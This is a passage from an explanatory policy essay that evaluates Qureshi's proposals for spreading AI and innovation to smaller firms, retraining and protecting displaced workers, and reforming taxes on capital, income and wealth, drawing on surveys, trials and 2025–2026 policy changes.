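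This is in tension with another suggestion in his 2018 op-ed, to ban patents on government-supported research so that every firm could use it. A company without a patent has less protection from rivals, so its profits may be lower and a public stake in it worth less. Stanford University, for example, owned the patent on Google's original search method, licensed it to Google in return for shares, and sold the shares for $336 million in 2005. Under Qureshi's ban, Stanford would have had no patent to license. Rivals could have used the method freely, and the public might have gained more from the competition than Stanford did from the shares.

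The two ideas can work together if governments apply them to different things. Basic methods that many firms could use should be open to all, while a company that receives public money to develop a particular product could have to repay some of it. Ordinary company tax avoids the conflict, since the government collects it from whichever firms profit from the open research. Qureshi doesn't make this distinction. Neither the 2020 brief nor the 2021 paper repeats the proposed ban.

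Qureshi recognizes that public shareholdings are controversial. He suggests that stakes could be passive and temporary, with independent managers protected from daily political pressure, and that the money should go to risky work that private investors wouldn't fund alone. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the company had already been awarded. The stake came without a board seat, but the Commerce Department arranged it directly rather than through an independent body. Because Intel is already a very large company, the deal also did little for Qureshi's aim of widening access to technology.

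### Grants for young firms

Venture capital is the main private source of money for risky startups, but the top 5 percent of US venture capital investors raise half of it. Qureshi therefore wants to strengthen two federal programs, Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer, and to shift more of their money into early awards for small and young firms.

This proposal is based on Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017), a study of grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cutoff. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should have been similar in most other ways. A first-phase award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 percent to 19 percent, and also increased its patenting and revenue. Second-phase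 awards of about $1 million had no clear effect on venture capital and only a small effect on patents.

Howell argues that the early money pays for a prototype, which reduces investors' doubts about whether the technology works. The benefits were larger for firms that had more trouble raising money. The money for ten second-phase awards could instead fund about 65 first-phase awards. If every extra winner did as well as the firms near Howell's cutoff, about six more firms would get venture capital. The true number would probably be lower, because the agency would have to fund lower-ranked applicants.

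Howell studied grants for energy technology, and grants for software or medicine may work differently. The results for second-phase grants are also harder to interpret, because many first-phase winners never applied for the second, including some that had already found private money. Still, the proposal is specific, and the clear comparison behind it makes it the best supported in Qureshi's innovation program.

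Congress let the legal authority for both programs lapse at the end of September 2025, which stopped new awards, and restored it in April 2026. A six-month gap is hard on a startup with no other income, regardless of the balance between early and later awards.

### What keeps smaller firms from using AI?

Research grants help firms that invent things, which most small firms aren't trying to do. The gap between frontier firms and the rest depends largely on whether ordinary businesses use existing technology, which now includes AI.

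A quarter of US establishments now use AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article that draws on Census Bureau survey figures. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. More than half of establishments with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than 10 employees.

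In the first part of the year, about 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of firms with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Between December and May, use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Use ranged from about 40 percent in the information sector to 14 percent in retail.

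Estimates of AI use vary widely, partly because some count firms and others count the workers in them. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in a Census survey that 18 percent of US firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites another survey in which firms using AI employed 78 percent of workers, so the choice of questions and firms must also matter. Only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted answered the Census questions. The size of the gap in AI use between large and small firms is therefore uncertain, though there is a gap in Europe too.

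Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, surveyed around 6,000 firms in 12 countries in 2025. Some 87 percent of large firms used AI at least a little, compared with 60 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees. But only 7 or 8 percent of firms used it significantly, whatever their size. They also asked firms with little or no AI use what was holding them back:

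| Reason | Firms with under 250 employees | Larger firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of AI skills | 24% | 26% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20% | 8% |
| Doesn't work with existing systems | 17% | 23% |
| Data, privacy and ethical concerns | 16% | 23% |

A lack of skills is the problem firms report most often, which supports Qureshi's emphasis on training. But large firms report it as often as small ones, so it doesn't explain why small firms are behind. The clearest difference is that small firms are more likely to see no use for AI.

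American evidence is similar. The North Carolina Department of Commerce found that 63 percent of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months thought it didn't apply to their work. About 22 percent said they didn't know enough about it, and only 6 percent cited a lack of skilled workers.

Cost seems to matter less. Only 9 percent of the euro-area firms said AI cost more than it was worth, and 7 percent of the North Carolina businesses cited cost. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* says falling costs have made AI easier for small businesses to adopt. The survey answers may understate the full expense, since training staff and replacing old systems also cost money.

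Patents aren't among the main reasons in either survey. A plumber who pays for an AI service doesn't normally negotiate a patent license, because the company selling the service handles that. Patents matter more to a startup that wants to build a competing product. Patent reform could therefore bring in more suppliers and lower prices, but it does little directly for a firm that sees no use for those suppliers' products.

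Some of those firms may be right. Ferrando and colleagues found no significant difference in productivity between AI users and other firms overall, although users in technology and research were more likely to report gains. Other firms may not know what AI could do for them. Qureshi's university links might help some of these firms, but most of his innovation proposals are for firms that already want to develop something new.

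Information alone may increase AI adoption somewhat. About 80 percent of the euro-area firms underestimated how many of their competitors were investing in AI. In a randomized experiment, researchers told some firms the true figures for past investment, and those firms raised their planned rate of AI investment by nearly 2 percentage points. Large firms had underestimated their competitors even more than small ones had, so publishing such figures might speed up adoption without narrowing the gap between large and small firms.

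## How would he prepare and protect workers, and what would he tax?

To ease the shortage of skills, Qureshi wants governments to help people retrain throughout their careers and support them between jobs. He would also change a tax system that he thinks rewards firms for replacing workers with machines.

### Training throughout a career

Almost two-thirds of American workers have no college degree, and about a quarter of workers in OECD countries report that their skills don't match their jobs. In his 2021 paper, Qureshi argues that the need for retraining has grown much faster than the supply, and that lower-skilled workers find it hardest to get. He wants far more continuing education at colleges and vocational schools, and a larger role for apprenticeships, which let people earn a wage while they learn. He also wants student grants, loans and tax breaks to help older adults who return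 to study. In his 2020 Brookings brief, he proposes more support through two existing US laws, the Higher Education Act and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, but sets no budget.

American policy has moved somewhat toward his agenda. In 2025 Congress extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job-training courses of eight to fifteen weeks, starting in July 2026. Apprenticeships have bipartisan support, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), but applied training still gets a small fraction of higher education's subsidy.

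His most distinctive training proposal is the lifelong learning account, in which workers build up rights to training that they keep when they change jobs. Employers may not want to pay for skills that workers can take to a rival, and an account avoids this problem. Qureshi's examples are France and Singapore. France credits most workers with €500 a year, up to €5,000, and low-qualified workers with €800 a year, up to €8,000. Singapore gave citizens aged 25 and over S$500 in 2016, and in 2024 it added S$4,000 for those aged 40 and over.

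After the government launched an app for the French account in late 2019, the number of courses started each year rose from about half a million in 2019 to about two million in 2021. The French financial intelligence unit reported €43 million of suspected fraud in 2021, up from €8 million a year earlier. France banned cold calls about the accounts in 2022 and began charging most users €100 per course in 2024. In Singapore, about 4,400 people made false claims worth S$2.2 million soon after the scheme began.

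It is less clear whether the accounts reach the right people or raise their pay. A 2019 OECD review found that low-skilled workers generally used individual training schemes less than high-skilled workers. The effect on earnings is hard to measure because both countries offered accounts so widely that researchers have few similar people without one for comparison. A Swiss experiment with adult education vouchers gives some idea of the effect. Guido Schwerdt and colleagues studied about 2,400 people who received vouchers at random and found no significant average effect on earnings or employment a year later. People with little education seemed to benefit most, but they were the least likely to use their vouchers.

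### What have US training programs achieved?

General federal training has a weak record. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, reviews the main evaluations and doubts that retraining will do much for workers displaced by AI. In a randomized trial of the Job Training Partnership Act, a program for disadvantaged workers, Howard Bloom and colleagues found modest earnings gains for adults, though not for young people. Jacobs is therefore too harsh when he writes that the trial found no significant gains in employment or earnings. In a later trial of the program's successor, the Workforce Investment Act, intensive one-to-one counseling improved employment and earnings, but training had no positive effect in the first 30 months.

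Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer match for automation, because it retrained people who had lost their jobs to imports. Jacobs cites a study which found that participants still earned slightly less after four years than similar displaced workers outside the program. Benjamin Hyman's result is more hopeful. He compared workers whose applications went to lenient and strict investigators, and found that those who got help because of a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Retraining may therefore raise earnings slowly, which is hard on workers without savings. The program stopped accepting newly displaced workers in 2022.

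Sector-based programs have done much better. They train people for jobs in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology, and work closely with its employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of several such programs and found earnings gains from a little over 10 percent to more than 30 percent. The gains came largely from moving people into better-paid occupations, not just from getting more of them into work.

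However, these programs usually screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so they might help people who don't pass the screening less. Jacobs adds that they may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them. The evidence supports Qureshi's call for employer partnerships much better than his call to scale up continuing education in general. It also suggests combining learning accounts with personal advice, since the people who most need training are the least likely to arrange it themselves.

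### Does AI replace tasks or whole jobs?

Who needs this help depends on whose work AI takes over. In his 2022 chapter in the report by Autor and colleagues, Qureshi expected AI to displace higher-skilled workers more from particular tasks than from whole jobs. He and Coulibaly repeated this in their 2024 Brookings commentary and added that skilled workers can usually adapt more easily.

The technology has changed a great deal since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (2026) reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks. METR's tasks are largely in software, and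 a real job also involves deciding what needs doing and dealing with other people. But an AI system that can finish several days' work is much closer to replacing a whole job than one that drafts an email.

Automating only some of the tasks in a job can also eliminate jobs. Suppose AI takes over 40 percent of the work of a ten-person team. Six people can do the rest, so the employer needs all ten only if demand for the team's work rises by two-thirds. Cheaper services attract more customers, but demand may not grow that much.

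So far, employment figures fit Qureshi's view better than the capability tests do. In June 2026, Brookings described overall unemployment as low and found no consensus on AI's effect on jobs. Meta laid off 8,000 employees that May, citing a pivot to AI, but critics suspect that some technology companies blame AI for cuts that follow over-hiring. Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. A company can shrink an occupation without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners.

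The claim that skilled workers adapt more easily has stronger support. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, looked at savings, age, skills and local job opportunities. Of the 37.1 million US workers in highly exposed jobs, 26.5 million are in occupations where people could, on average, change jobs successfully. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, could not, and 86 percent of them are women. Qureshi's older concern about clerical workers is therefore still a good guide to who needs help first. His forecast for skilled professionals looks much less reliable, particularly for people trying to enter those professions.

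### Protecting workers between jobs

Qureshi would rather help workers move to new jobs than keep them in jobs that technology has made obsolete. In his BBVA OpenMind article he criticizes the strict job protection laws of many European countries and prefers unemployment insurance that encourages people to retrain and find new work. He also mentions wage insurance, which replaces part of the income a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. For example, if a worker's salary fell from $60,000 to $40,000, insurance that covers half the loss would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time.

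Some evidence supports wage insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over, and Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance for older workers displaced by AI, paid for by owners of capital. The Carnegie Endowment recommends pilots, which makes sense because nobody knows how well the results for workers displaced by trade would apply to those displaced by AI.

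Portable benefits would follow a worker from job to job. One option Qureshi lists is an account that pools contributions toward benefits such as pensions and health care. This would especially help gig workers, because a driver who works for three apps may have no employer that pays for benefits. Qureshi doesn't specify how much each company should contribute, which is likely to be the most disputed part.

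Qureshi lists universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and a negative income tax (a payment to people whose income falls below a threshold) as other options but adopts neither. He notes that many social security systems are already short of money. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for unemployment insurance instead on practical grounds. That program already exists in every state, and its spending rises automatically when people lose their jobs, whereas a new universal program would need new rules and political support.

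Qureshi also wants to strengthen workers' bargaining position. Noncompete clauses, which stop people from leaving for a rival, and excessive licensing requirements make it harder to change jobs. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most noncompetes in April 2024, but a Texas judge struck it down that August, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. Minimum wages and collective bargaining help workers get a fair share when employers have market power. But collective bargaining would need a major revival to help many of the workers AI affects. Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to unions, and Brookings notes that workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are the least likely to be members.

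### The tax advantage of machines

Qureshi's main complaint about business taxes is that they favor capital over labor. He cites Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, which estimates that US effective tax rates in the 2010s were 25.5 to 33.5 percent for labor and 5 to 10 percent for capital. An effective rate is the share of income paid in tax after allowances and deductions.

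A simple example shows how this can cause excessive automation, meaning automation that displaces workers while adding little to productivity. Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 105. Treating the taxes as additions to cost, at 28 percent for the worker and 8 percent for the machine, gives:

worker: 100 × 1.28 = 128

machine: 105 × 1.08 = 113.4

The firm saves 14.6 by choosing the machine, although the machine uses 5 more in resources than the worker. It would keep choosing the machine until the machine's pre-tax price reached about 118.5. With equal tax rates, it would choose the worker. If the machine cost 90 before tax, the firm would choose it under either set of tax rates, so equal taxes would still allow automation that saves resources.

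Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 percent. These figures come from an economic model, not from a country that tried the policy. Even if the figures are right, tax reform would reverse less than a tenth of the roughly 10-point fall in labor's share that Qureshi reports.

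To reduce the bias, Qureshi suggests in his 2020 Brookings brief raising the corporate tax rate and cutting "overly generous" depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits. The sooner a firm can take these deductions, the more they are worth. With a 21 percent tax rate, a firm that buys a $1 million machine saves $210,000 in tax if it deducts the full cost immediately. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, the saving is worth only about $181,000 today at a discount rate of 8 percent.

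Expensing, which lets a firm deduct an investment's full cost immediately, can cut the business-level tax to zero if the investment is equity-financed, according to RealClearMarkets' *The Unsung Hero of the OBBBA* (2025). When a firm buys a machine, the government in effect pays 21 percent of the cost and later takes 21 percent of the earnings, so the tax doesn't change the firm's percentage return. The zero rate is for a new investment that only just breaks even. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes it from the average rate a company pays on all its income, which can be much higher.

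By the same arithmetic, Qureshi's two goals conflict. He wants to raise taxes on profits inflated by economic rents from market power, and to reduce the tax advantage of machines. With full expensing, a higher corporate tax rate would fall mainly on those rents and discourage little ordinary investment, but it would leave most of the machines' tax advantage in place. Cutting depreciation allowances would reduce that advantage, but it would also make useful equipment more expensive, including equipment that smaller firms need to catch up. He doesn't say which goal should come first.

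Critics also dispute the diagnosis. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* argues that calling self-checkout machines unproductive ignores what staff can do once they leave the till. The objection is fair where stores give those staff other useful work, but weaker where they cut jobs. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes that capital is undertaxed and warns that heavy AI taxes would push development offshore. This warning applies less to Qureshi because he proposes changes to general business taxes, not a special tax on AI, but a company can still build its data center in another country.

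Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, differ from Qureshi on what to tax. They agree that taxation will have to shift away from labor as AI reduces demand for it, but they distinguish final services from productive investment. A tax on an AI service that a household buys falls on consumption, whereas a tax on a factory's AI system raises the cost of producing other things. Their approach could make up for lost revenue while harming investment less, though it would do less than Qureshi's to influence whether a firm chooses a worker or a machine.

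US policy has gone the opposite way from his proposals. The 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 percent, according to Brosy's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*. The share of equipment costs that firms could deduct immediately was due to fall to 40 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America’s Economic Growth* (2025). The 2025 law instead made full expensing permanent for equipment that firms put into use after January 19, 2025. Full expensing also covers certain software, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2025 Tax Act*, and the law restored immediate deductions for research in the United States. In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson proposed through The Hamilton Project that Congress bring taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on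 equipment and software.

### Taxes on income and wealth

For low-paid workers, Qureshi favors earned-income tax credits, which encourage people to work by topping up their wages. Employers may capture part of the benefit by offering lower pay, which is one reason to combine the credits with a minimum wage. He also suggests funding more social benefits from general taxation, so that social security contributions add less to the cost of employing someone. This would make it easier to cover gig workers, but it would narrow the gap between taxes on labor and capital only if the replacement revenue came from capital, because a higher income tax would still fall mostly on wages.

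The average top income tax rate in OECD countries fell from 62 percent in 1981 to 35 percent in 2015. Qureshi thinks governments can make taxes more progressive without raising rates sharply, by cutting tax breaks that favor the rich. A $10,000 deduction saves someone $3,700 at a top rate of 37 percent but only $1,200 at a top rate of 12 percent. He doesn't list the breaks he would remove, and many have determined defenders.

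He also wants governments to make better use of wealth taxes, but sets no rate or threshold. The usual objections are that rich people will leave and that tax officials can't easily value private companies or art. Many governments have found these taxes hard to sustain, and the number of OECD countries with an annual wealth tax fell from twelve in 1990 to four in 2017. The New Economics Foundation's *The case for G20 coordination of wealth tax* (2026) suggests a threshold of perhaps €100 million, few exemptions and coordination among the G20 countries. A high threshold would mean fewer fortunes to value, and coordination would leave rich people fewer places to move to. But the largest fortunes often consist of shares in private companies, which are among the hardest assets to value.

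The economist Gabriel Zucman's version is a minimum tax. Under a 2 percent minimum, someone with €1 billion who had already paid €3 million in income tax would owe another €17 million. France's National Assembly passed such a tax in February 2025, but the Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October.

International cooperation matters for company taxes too. The average corporate rate in advanced economies fell from about 45 percent in 1990 to 26 percent in 2015, partly because countries competed for investment. In his 2020 Brookings essay, *Tackling the inequality pandemic*, Qureshi argues that digital business makes tax cooperation even more important. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for large multinationals. In January 2026 they weakened the agreement by exempting American groups from its main cross-border rules, though countries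 can still charge those groups a minimum tax on profits earned within their borders.

Qureshi emphasizes the growth of intangible assets but has no specific proposal for taxing them. A company can put a patent in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay royalties there, which moves profits out of the countries where it makes its sales. Ciuriak and Akinyi, in *Taxing Capital in the Age of Intangibles*, argue that this profit shifting is worse for developing countries and question whether the international agreement is an adequate response. Closing loopholes and cooperating across borders, as Qureshi recommends, would help, but wouldn't settle which country should tax the income from software or data that a company uses everywhere.

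### How do his remedies compare with newer ones?

Brookings sorts the many proposals of 2026 into four types, which show where Qureshi's agenda is strong and where it has gaps.

| Type | Examples from 2026 | Qureshi's position |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes, to slow automation | Laws requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions | Proposes none and prefers to help workers move |
| Steers, to influence employers and workers | Taxes and public purchasing that favor AI designed to help workers | Wants less tax bias toward capital and more labor-friendly public research |
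| Buffers, to reduce harm | Retraining and better unemployment insurance | Supports both, along with portable benefits |
| Shifts, to change the role of work and ownership | A shorter work week and public wealth funds | Lists basic income as an option and calls for new thinking on capital ownership |

The lack of limits on automation matters most if AI displaces people faster than they can retrain. Some states have already set limits. In 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college faculty and mental health professionals. But limits can also keep useful technology out of the organizations that are slowest to adopt it, which would work against Qureshi's main goal. Temporary limits in a few sensitive occupations would fit his agenda better than a general restriction on automation.
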